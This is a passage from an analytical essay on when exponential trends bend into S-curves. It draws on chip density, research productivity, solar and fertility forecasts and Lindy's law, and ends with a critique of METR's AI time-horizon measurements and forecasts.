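Components on a chip doubled about every two years. In 35 years that is a factor of about 185,000, while corn yields doubled once.

Smil later made a stronger claim, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?*, that agriculture, energy, transport and large engineering projects have seen no exponential growth at all. The average growth rates in his own table can be consistent with this, because growth of 2% a year is exponential only if the rate is steady, and an average doesn't show that it was. American corn yields, for example, have grown in something closer to a straight line, rising by about two bushels an acre each year since the 1950s. That was about 5% a year at first and is only about 1% now.

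Some of the things Smil measures could never have improved the way chips did. A power station that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity can't double its efficiency twice. Smil also says people wrongly expect solar cells to improve like electronics. Solar cells do improve more slowly than electronics, but Farmer and Lafond found that the price of solar modules had halved about every seven years, which is nearly twice as fast as anything in Smil's table.

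His argument works well against people who use Moore's law to predict cheap energy or fast travel, but it is no reason to expect chips to slow down. However, a product that combines chips with technologies that improve more slowly, such as a self-driving electric car, will not improve as fast as its chips, just as wind farms got cheaper more slowly than their turbines.

### Steady doubling has taken more and more research

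The most important evidence against assuming that doubling will continue concerns what it took to keep it going. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly skilled workers. The density of components on chips kept doubling every two years or so, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, as the paper defines it, fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

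They found that research productivity also fell by about 5% a year in crop breeding, and at a similar rate in the treatment of cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85% of the firms they studied.

Kurzweil's first argument suggests the objection that perhaps research gets harder within each technology, but people keep escaping the problem by inventing new ones. Bloom and colleagues tested this by looking at the whole American economy, where any benefit from new technologies should show up. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity was growing no faster than before. New technologies kept growth going, but it still required more and more researchers.

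Nintil checked whether Intel was distorting the figures for chips, since Intel spent far more on research than any other company and might simply have become less efficient. Nintil left Intel out, counted only the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the firms that supply manufacturing equipment, and still found that research effort had risen about eightfold between 1995 and 2015.

Its meaning is more open to argument. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal result of constant effort. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first, with about 25 times as many researchers. Measured by the density each researcher adds, productivity had soared. Bloom and colleagues partly agree. They write that a more accurate title for their paper might have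 asked whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve, which is the question that matters to a forecaster extending an exponential trend.

#### What happens when the research stops growing

According to these figures, each doubling of chip density took about 15% more research than the one before. If that stays true but the number of researchers stops growing, each doubling will take about 15% longer than the last. In 20 years density would then double about six times instead of ten, and ten doublings would take more than 40 years. Because the slowdown would be gradual, a forecaster watching only the chips might take several years to notice it.

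Improvement in spacecraft may already have slowed in a similar way. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) studied how long craft sent to the Moon, planets and other bodies kept working. The craft's lifespans doubled about every seven years overall, but most of the improvement came before the 1990s. For NASA's craft since then, the doubling time was 17 years.

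Berleant and colleagues also fitted Wright's law to the data and found that lifespans doubled each time the total number of spacecraft grew by 32%. Under Wright's law, the improvement would slow if the number launched each year stopped growing. Part of the early trend, however, comes from dating each craft by the year it stopped working. The first one flew in 1959, so none that stopped in 1965 could have lasted more than about six years.

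The supply of researchers is also limited. If their number grows by 7% a year and the workforce by 1%, their share of the workforce doubles every 12 years. An industry that starts by employing one in a thousand workers as researchers could sustain this growth for 80 years before it employed one in ten. Nintil thinks the danger of research taking up a large share of the economy is remote, which seems right for a single industry.

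Ord describes an idea from Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, that the extra researchers in the past came from a growing population. Better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the larger population kept improving technology even though each new idea was harder to find. Population growth is now slowing in most of the world, though AI systems that can do research might make up for it.

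For most products, research runs short of money long before it runs short of people. Companies pay for research out of their sales, so once buyers have enough and sales level off, the research budget usually does too. That slows progress even on improvements that some buyers still want.

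## How far one can tell an S-curve before it bends

An S-curve gives some warning before it flattens, because its growth rate falls as it nears the ceiling. On a logistic curve,

growth rate = k(1 − f)

where k is the early growth rate and f is the fraction of the ceiling that the technology has reached.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the start | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
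| 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 95% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 75% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

At 10% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only a tenth, though little more than three doublings remain. If storage starts out doubling every year, its initial growth rate, k, is 0.693, and the slowdown is about 0.07. The iPod's yearly growth varied around its average by 0.18 on the same scale, and the iPod was steadier than most fast-improving technologies. With that much noise, even a forecaster who knew k exactly would need about 27 years of data at the slower rate to be reasonably sure that growth had slowed. But the curve takes just over three years to go from 10% to 50% of its ceiling.

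### Two ceilings that fit the same measurements

The table shows five invented measurements and two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 100 and a k of 0.70, and the other with a ceiling of 10,000 and a k of 0.665.

| Year | Measured | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.6 |
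| 6 | – | 40 | 55 |
| 10 | – | 92 | 731 |
| 20 | – | 100 | 9,838 |

Both curves typically miss the measurements by about 6%, so neither fits clearly better. Fast growth that has begun to slow looks almost the same as steady growth at a slightly lower rate. The curves are only 13% apart in year 5. They separate clearly in year 6, when the S-curve has already reached 40% of its ceiling.

More measurements don't necessarily show where an S-curve will bend. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier picked an S-curve at random, added noise to it and had a computer refit the curve as each new point arrived. The fit was still wrong after more than 40 points, when the exponential phase was over, and came right only once the points began to level off.

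Crozier's computer was at least set to look for a logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that when the type of curve is unknown, even perfect data may be useless for predicting the ceiling. In the logistic equation, the factor 1 − x/L gradually slows growth from the start. But growth could also stay exactly exponential until the technology reaches half its ceiling. A technology with a ceiling of 100 would then follow the same path to 50 as one with a ceiling of 10,000.

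Satisfied buyers can cause a late slowdown of this kind. In the earlier example of ten million music lovers, the firm's storage figures would have doubled steadily, with no earlier sign of slowing, until the doubling stopped.

Early buyers may also differ from later ones, so a new product's early sales may be a poor guide to how many other people will buy it. Sandberg and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated an epidemic in a population split into two groups, with 10% of people in one and 90% in the other. Two very different sets of assumptions about the groups' immunity and incubation periods produced the same number of cases for 18 days, after which the curves diverged sharply.

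### How much of the curve a fit needs

Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, gives a rule of thumb from about 35,000 fits to simulated data, a study he carried out with Alain Debecker. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. (He later put the confidence at 95% for what seems to be the same case.)

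A logistic curve is half complete at its inflection point, when the level can only double once more. A forecaster must already know roughly where the ceiling is to tell whether the data cover half of the curve, and the fit is a bad guide to this. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level and the inflection point close to the present, so a trend can look half finished at almost any stage.

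Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, describes the same bias after fitting 15,000 to 20,000 curves to historical data. Whatever program he used, the curve flattened as early and as low as the data allowed. To compensate, he fits each series several times with different weights on the points, and keeps the highest ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years. The bias may also help explain why he set the ceilings for chips and internet use too low.

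Oil forecasts show how long people can keep predicting a peak too early. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, though shale drilling took it past that level in 2018. World production continued to grow after 2000, even as forecasters kept predicting that it would soon peak.

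### Spain's first wave

Epidemics should be easier to forecast than technology, since researchers know how infections spread and get new figures every day. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tested how well they could forecast Spain's first wave of COVID-19. Their model divided people into those who could catch the disease, those in confinement, those infected, and those who had recovered or died. They fitted it to the number of active cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the lockdown began.

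Growth in cases was already slowing, and the model fit the past data well. But the lockdown made cases peak in only 26% of the model's predicted outcomes. In the other 74%, cases kept growing exponentially at a slower rate, after an early slowdown that looked much the same.

Cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't prove the 26% wrong, because Spain's closure of all non-essential businesses on 30 March may have changed the outcome. Even after the peak, the model's estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

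Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data from an epidemic that the lockdown would not stop. The predicted outcomes still varied widely, and the model gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed. A slowdown is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to end. Growth in the storage capacity of portable devices, for example, slowed after 2007 but did not stop.

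### Solar power and birth rates

Forecasters who expect a bend often expect it too soon. Solar power generation, for example, grew by 42% a year between 2000 and 2010, reaching 32 terawatt-hours (TWh). The central scenario in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2012* projected 332 TWh in 2020 and 846 TWh in 2035, which implies growth of 26% a year until 2020 and only 6% a year after that. Actual generation was more than 800 TWh in 2020 and had passed the 2035 projection by 2021.

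Energi og Klima's *IEA misses the point on solar* calculated that the scenario implied an average of no more than 26 gigawatts (GW) of new solar capacity a year until 2035, less than the 27.4 GW installed in 2011 alone. Annual installations reached nearly 600 GW in 2025, according to the IEA forecast in TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. That is about 22 times the 2011 figure, a doubling roughly every three years.

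Yearly installations are the slope of the curve for total capacity, and an S-curve is steepest at its inflection point. A forecast that installations will level off or fall therefore implies that the curve is at its inflection point now. The IEA repeatedly made such forecasts for solar power. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* points out that the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations but still projected a flat trend from there. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the agency's latest outlook had installations declining steadily until 2035. The agency's 2025 forecasts had installations falling in 2026 and running at between about 540 and 650 GW a year by 2035.

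In the IEA's defence, its central scenario describes what would happen under the policies governments had announced, not its best guess, and governments later did more. But its shorter-term forecasts were too low as well. In 2020 the IEA's *Forecast overview* put new solar in 2022 at almost 120 GW, or 149 GW if conditions were favourable, but the world installed more than 200 GW.

Others made similar mistakes. The US Energy Information Administration's *International Energy Outlook 2016* projected that solar capacity in the richer European countries would be 93 GW in 2020, 2025 and 2030. The European Union alone passed 300 GW in 2024. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie predicted in 2019 that yearly solar installations worldwide would top out at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. They reached about 135 GW in 2020,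 despite the pandemic.

The United Nations had similar trouble predicting when falling birth rates would turn. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime at current birth rates. Between 2010 and 2019 it fell from 1.22 to 0.91 in South Korea and from 1.86 to 1.36 in Finland. Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compared these figures with the UN's successive projections. The 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2017 projections all showed both countries' rates recovering almost at once, and only the 2019 projection showed a little more decline first.

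The blog mostly chose countries where fertility had fallen fastest, so it was bound to find projections that were too high. A reader replied that fertility had fallen less than the UN expected in most of the countries where most future births will occur. According to The Economist's *The UN revises down its population forecasts*, the UN had a good record on world population but had made mistakes about individual countries.

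Correcting for this error can also go wrong, as it did at South Korea's statistics office. Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'* reported that the office had repeatedly pushed back the year in which it expected the birth rate to bottom out. In 2021 it forecast a low of 0.70 in 2024, followed by a recovery. In December 2023, according to The Japan Times (2023), it moved the low to 0.65 in 2025. The rate bottomed out at 0.72 in 2023 and rose to 0.75 in 2024, so the office had replaced a nearly correct forecast with a worse one in the year the decline ended.

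### Expecting a trend to last as long again

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, uses the solar and birth-rate forecasts to answer a common objection to forecasts of AI progress, that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Alexander agrees, but points out that the bend need not come when someone happens to analyse the data. His third example is an S-curve that researchers fitted to measurements of AI ability by the evaluation group METR. All three forecasts placed the bend too early. One could just as easily collect forecasts that missed a bend, such as the chip industry's prediction of 29 GHz processors or the prediction of a 160,000 GB iPod.

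Alexander's main advice is to model whatever is producing the trend. For an epidemic, this means finding out how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many can still catch it. He also uses the example of the airspeed record, which rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, doubling about every 11 years, and has not been broken since. Propellers gave way to jets, and Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the last type of engine, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next. Unwillingness to pay seems to have mattered more than the engineering limit, because the X-15, an air-launched rocket plane, had already flown at more than twice the 1976 record in 1967, though air-launched flights don't count towards the record.

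For a trend nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has. Someone who reads that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago can reasonably expect another eruption soon, but if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, arriving in the last hour before the next eruption would be a remarkable coincidence. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made a similar argument in 1993.

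The rule follows from assuming that we come across the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it is a years old and will last T years in all. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least y more years if a/T is no more than a/(a + y), so

chance of lasting at least y more years = a/(a + y)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or about 22%.

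| Trend ends within | Chance, for a seven-year-old trend |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5% |
| 2 years | 22% |
| 7 years | 50% |
| 21 years | 75% |
| 63 years | 90% |

Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because the formula gives some weight to extremely long durations, including a 1% chance of at least 693 more years. He allows for this in a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which gives a 25% chance that an advance as important as the one behind today's language models will arrive within three years. That earlier advance was then nine years old, and the formula gives a 25% chance for a period a third as long.

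#### Do we see trends at a random moment?

Some of the essay's readers doubted it. One argued that more people hear about a trend as it goes on, so most of them come across it late. If the number of people noticing a trend rises in proportion to its age, a, the chance of it lasting at least y more years becomes (a/(a + y))². A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years. Its median remaining life falls to 2.9 years, and the mean falls from infinity to seven years.

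The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible starting date for the AI trend, which would lower the chance that it ends within two years from 22% to 18%. Starting with modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, would lower the chance to 11%.

Other readers objected that the rule fits only some processes, since a person of 100, for example, won't live to 200. The physicist Carlton Caves made the same criticism of Gott, offering to bet that old dogs would not reach twice their age. The formula assumes that, before we know something's current age, a total lifespan between 10 and 20 years is no more likely than one between 100 and 200. We know enough about the lifespans of dogs, and usually of consumer products, to reject that assumption.

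Alexander's defenders replied that he recommended the rule only for cases where we know nothing useful, and that anyone who rejects its answer should say what they know. That seems fair, though forecasters almost always know something.

Like Brooks, another reader argued that nobody can count on the next invention arriving in time, and gave nails as an example. A series of inventions cut their cost by more than 90%, but it stopped falling around the middle of the twentieth century and has since risen slightly.

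The rule would have helped with the iPod. By 2007 its storage had been doubling for six years, so the rule gives a 14% chance that the doubling would end within a year and a 62% chance that it would end by 2017. Projecting the trend with typical noise, following Farmer and Lafond, gave only about a 4% chance that storage would be as low as it turned out to be. But the rule would have done badly with the airspeed record. By 1976 the record had been rising for 70 years, so the chance of no further increase would have seemed tiny. For any trend, the rule's median estimate of the time remaining is too short during the first half of the trend's life and too long during the second, and we can't use the rule to work out which half we are in.

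### Whether to draw the bend at all

A forecaster who doesn't know where the bend is must still decide whether to include one. *All exponentials are eventually s-curves*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, argued that a curve without a bend is certain to be wrong. The post drew many objections. One critic compared an exponential to the constant gravity that physicists assume when they calculate the path of a baseball. Gravity weakens with height, but not enough to matter in a ball game. Another critic thought a bend in the wrong place was worse than none, because people tend to draw the present at the halfway point.

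If a technology follows a logistic curve and has reached 10% of its ceiling, extending the original exponential by one doubling time gives a forecast about 10% too high. Extending it by three gives one 70% too high. At 1% of the ceiling, the error after three doubling times is only 7%. Exponential forecasts are therefore often accurate enough for one more doubling but much less reliable over ten.

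### What helps

Forecasting becomes much easier when the ceiling is known independently of the data. The share of adults who own a smartphone can't pass 100%. In a simple epidemic where each infected person initially infects three others, the epidemic starts to shrink once two-thirds of the population has been infected and become immune. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* suggests extending the exponential up to the known ceiling, then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it. On a logistic curve, the extended exponential reaches the ceiling at the inflection point, when the real quantity is at half the ceiling.

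Eyesight sets such a ceiling for phone screens. With the measurements Ashraf and colleagues later made, anyone in 2010 could have worked out that the average viewer would stop seeing any improvement less than half a doubling beyond the iPhone 4's pixel density. We can use such a limit to work out when improvement stops being useful, but manufacturers may take several years to accept it, as Sony did with its 4K phones.

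Knowing the early growth rate helps too, because a fit can then distinguish slower growth from growth that is slowing down. In 500 trials, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points in its first part. The true ceiling was 1, and the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Both averages look better than they should because the method started by assuming that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range with the true value at its midpoint. Individual estimates were also far less certain than the averages.

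A forecaster can also look at the resources that growth uses up. Each doubling of chip density has taken about 15% more research than the last, so a forecaster who learned of a plan to stop increasing research budgets could expect a slowdown before it appeared in the chips. With solar power, the falling price was a reason to expect more installations. The IEA's scenario held policy roughly constant, but panels were becoming cheap enough to sell with less and less government support.

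Evidence about buyers can give the earliest warning. In the invented music market, a survey of people's libraries would have let the firm predict the end of the doubling two steps ahead, while its storage figures still fit a perfect exponential. Sales figures can also give warning if fewer buyers choose the largest model each year even though the extra storage costs less. But a survey covers only the uses people already have. Asking iPod owners in 2007 about their music would have revealed little about how much storage they would later want for photos and videos on their phones.

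## What the measured trends in AI show

Many forecasts of AI progress extend one chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person and still be completed by the model with a given probability, usually 50%. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizons of the best models since 2019 lie close to a straight line. Anyone extending that line has to decide, as Brooks did with the iPod, which years to start from and whether the growth is about to slow.

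### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate.

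Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. These horizons describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

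A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has doubled

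In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR (2026) gives the resulting doubling times, and the last column of the table is calculated from them.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
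|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(Both figures in the first row use the old tasks for models from before 2023.)

Growth has clearly sped up, but how much depends on the tasks and the starting year. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

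METR last added a model to its chart on 8 May 2026, so the chart ends seven months before December 2026. That model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When it added the model, METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. None of the tasks takes a person longer than 30 hours, only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has human times for just five of those.

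Estimates near the end of the chart also depend heavily on how METR analyses the results. METR tried many alternative analyses for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the tasks it had made public cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success cut it to nine, even though that change can only improve the model's record, because a model that never fails easy tasks gets a steeper curve, which falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. Errors in the task lengths probably inflate the longest horizons too, since the time one person takes has only about an 80% chance of being within a factor of three of the true length.

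An error in one model's measured horizon matters little to a long forecast. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours instead of 12, every later milestone would arrive one doubling later, a delay of between three and seven months. The choice of doubling time matters more. If Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, would follow around February 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, but not until January 2028 if it doubles every 196 days.

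### An S-curve with its bend in June 2025

METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and because small changes in the early part of an S-curve can produce very different ceilings. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) did fit one, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, using METR's original estimates for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Scott Alexander's essay criticised a fit of this kind for placing the inflection point too early.

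OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, released just before and just after that date, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The curve is at half its ceiling on that date, so it must level off at a little over 200 minutes.

#### Why the newest models decided the fit

Ge and colleagues used least squares, which chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. They measured the errors on the horizon itself, while METR measures them on the logarithm of the horizon.

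Suppose a curve gives every model twice its measured horizon. The error is 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, which has a measured horizon of 5.4 minutes, and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has one of 173 minutes. Squaring the errors makes the second count about 1,000 times as much as the first. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally.

The S-curve's position therefore depended largely on the five models of 2025, and missing the older ones barely worsened the fit. If an S-curve with that ceiling passes close to the 2025 models, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, but METR measured more than five minutes.

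Least squares on minutes gives the most influence to the model whose horizon, in minutes, is least certain. METR's interval for GPT-4 ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and its interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411. The second interval is far wider in minutes, but in both cases the upper bound is roughly four to five times the lower. Fitting in minutes might be acceptable for predicting next month's horizon, but whether growth is exponential depends on ratios.

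The table shows the average squared errors that Ge and colleagues report. The researchers give no unit, but the sizes imply minutes, so the square root of each figure is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Average squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two components, each an S-curve | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two components, flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
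| Two components, each exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, but it is the only one of the five that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising that error. It also has one more adjustable number than METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they wanted to show that a plateau was plausible rather than to make a rigorous forecast.

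#### What later models did

The next table compares the S-curve with simple exponentials that start from METR's revised horizon for GPT-5, 214 minutes in August 2025.

| Forecast | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve, at its ceiling | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.8 hours | 8.4 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 9.3 hours | 13 hours |
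| Doubling every 89 days | 15 hours | 24 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours (5 to 66) | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

The S-curve failed within weeks. Part of the gap comes from METR's new tasks, but raising the curve's ceiling by 55%, as much as the new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate, brings it to only a little over five hours, well below the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview. The original seven-month doubling was also too slow. There was a sign that the S-curve might fail even before Ge and colleagues published. In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours on the old tasks, though the interval was wide enough to include three and a half.

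#### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss, because it gives a reason for a slowdown. They treat the horizon as a product:

horizon = c × B × (1 + gR)

B is the ability of the base model, which comes mostly from its size and training data. R is the skill of reasoning step by step before answering, which OpenAI began to train into its models with o1-preview in September 2024. R counts only for models trained to reason. The constants c and g set the scale. B and R each follow an S-curve, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 for B and 6 June 2026 for R. The S-curve model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, after which the product levels off unless researchers find something else as important as reasoning.

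This is Kurzweil's series of S-curves without his assumption that the next one arrives in time. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. In the simplified version they analyse, the growth rate only falls, because each component stops contributing once it passes its inflection point. The theorem alone therefore can't explain why METR's doubling times got shorter. The full model can reproduce this because it has reasoning switch on suddenly in 2024.

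OpenAI has since published figures that test the base component. They show how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. So Ge and colleagues were largely right that reasoning carried progress at OpenAI in those years. But pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2. A component that had used up its S-curve would not have done that. (The forecaster Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.)

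METR's chart ends two months before the forecasts diverge, so it can't show whether growth flattened after July. METR's later evidence from inside Anthropic, which runs to October, suggests that growth did not flatten.

### Whether equal steps on the chart are equally hard

METR's formula assumes that doubling the length of a task always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for AI based on which models had solved it, then compared this difficulty with the time the task takes people.

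Tasks got harder fairly steadily as they got longer, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The models most affected, roughly those of the GPT-4 period, had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

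Nguyen and Fithian tested their version by hiding a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them from the rest. It predicted better than a METR-style curve on all 12 of their scores, three of which test the 80% horizon. They don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, the values, once rescaled, nearly matched METR's estimates. The straight line therefore seems to describe a steady gain in ability, but the hours and minutes on the axis measure part of that gain poorly.

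Nobody knows whether the scale stays even beyond 30 hours. If tasks that take a person a month are barely harder for AI than tasks that take a week, the horizon could jump with little improvement in the models. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall even as the models keep improving.

#### The horizon at 80%

Someone deciding whether to give an AI a job without checking its work cares more about the 80% horizon, or an even stricter one. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. METR finds very similar trends at both levels, so the 80% horizon reaches a given length later than the 50% horizon does. A factor of ten is a little over three doublings, so the delay is between 10 and 22 months at the doubling times above.

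The delay may be shorter than that. If a model fails even a few very easy tasks, METR's whole curve becomes much shallower, which widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. With both changes at their largest, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would be only about three times its 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty ones could distort the result.

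### From the test to the workplace

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial to reveal much about real work. A program has to be able to score them, so they leave little room for judgement. None involves working with other people or AI systems, and mistakes along the way rarely have serious consequences.

Naam makes a similar case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that real research work is messier, and that the tasks AI can complete there are much shorter than the charts imply. He also finds that this gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than predicted by extensions of METR's trend or by *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025.

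METR accepts much of this. It found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. It likens its task lengths to the time a new employee or freelancer would need, since people who know a project well can often do the same work faster. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels.

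If the real tasks AI can manage are always a tenth as long as the test suggests, its performance on real work is 10 to 22 months behind the chart but improving at the same rate. Slower growth on real work would be a much bigger problem for forecasters, because the delay would keep getting longer. So the important part of Naam's argument is that the gap is growing.

Naam's comparison rests on only four months of workplace data. METR published no new horizons in those months, so he is comparing the data with extrapolations rather than measured horizons. The data could also understate progress, because staff may give better models harder and less clearly defined tasks, which would hold down the success rate. I would give his data more weight than METR's chart when judging what companies can delegate today, but they are not yet strong evidence that progress has slowed.

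### When a test levels off and ability doesn't

METR's formula also shows how a test can flatten while ability keeps growing exponentially. Rearranging it gives the odds of success:

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

If a test consists of one-hour tasks and the horizon h doubles at a steady rate, the odds of success also grow exponentially, and the score follows an exact logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The table uses β = 0.6.

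| Horizon | Score on one-hour tasks | Gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30% | – |
| 1 hour | 50% | 20 points |
| 4 hours | 70% | 20 points |
| 16 hours | 84% | 14 points |
| 64 hours | 92% | 8 points |

Each row is two doublings after the previous one, so the model improves at the same rate throughout the table. The length of the tasks determines the inflection point, which comes when the horizon reaches one hour. As with the purity of insulin, plotting the odds or the share of failures avoids the mistake, at least until failures are so rare that most come from chance and faulty questions.

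A time horizon has no maximum, but METR can measure it only if some tasks are still too hard for the model. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which is why its interval stretched from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR could tell that the model was better than earlier ones, but not by how much. It could add longer tasks, but people would have to spend days or weeks on each one to time it, and doubling the length of the longest task would extend the chart by only one doubling time.

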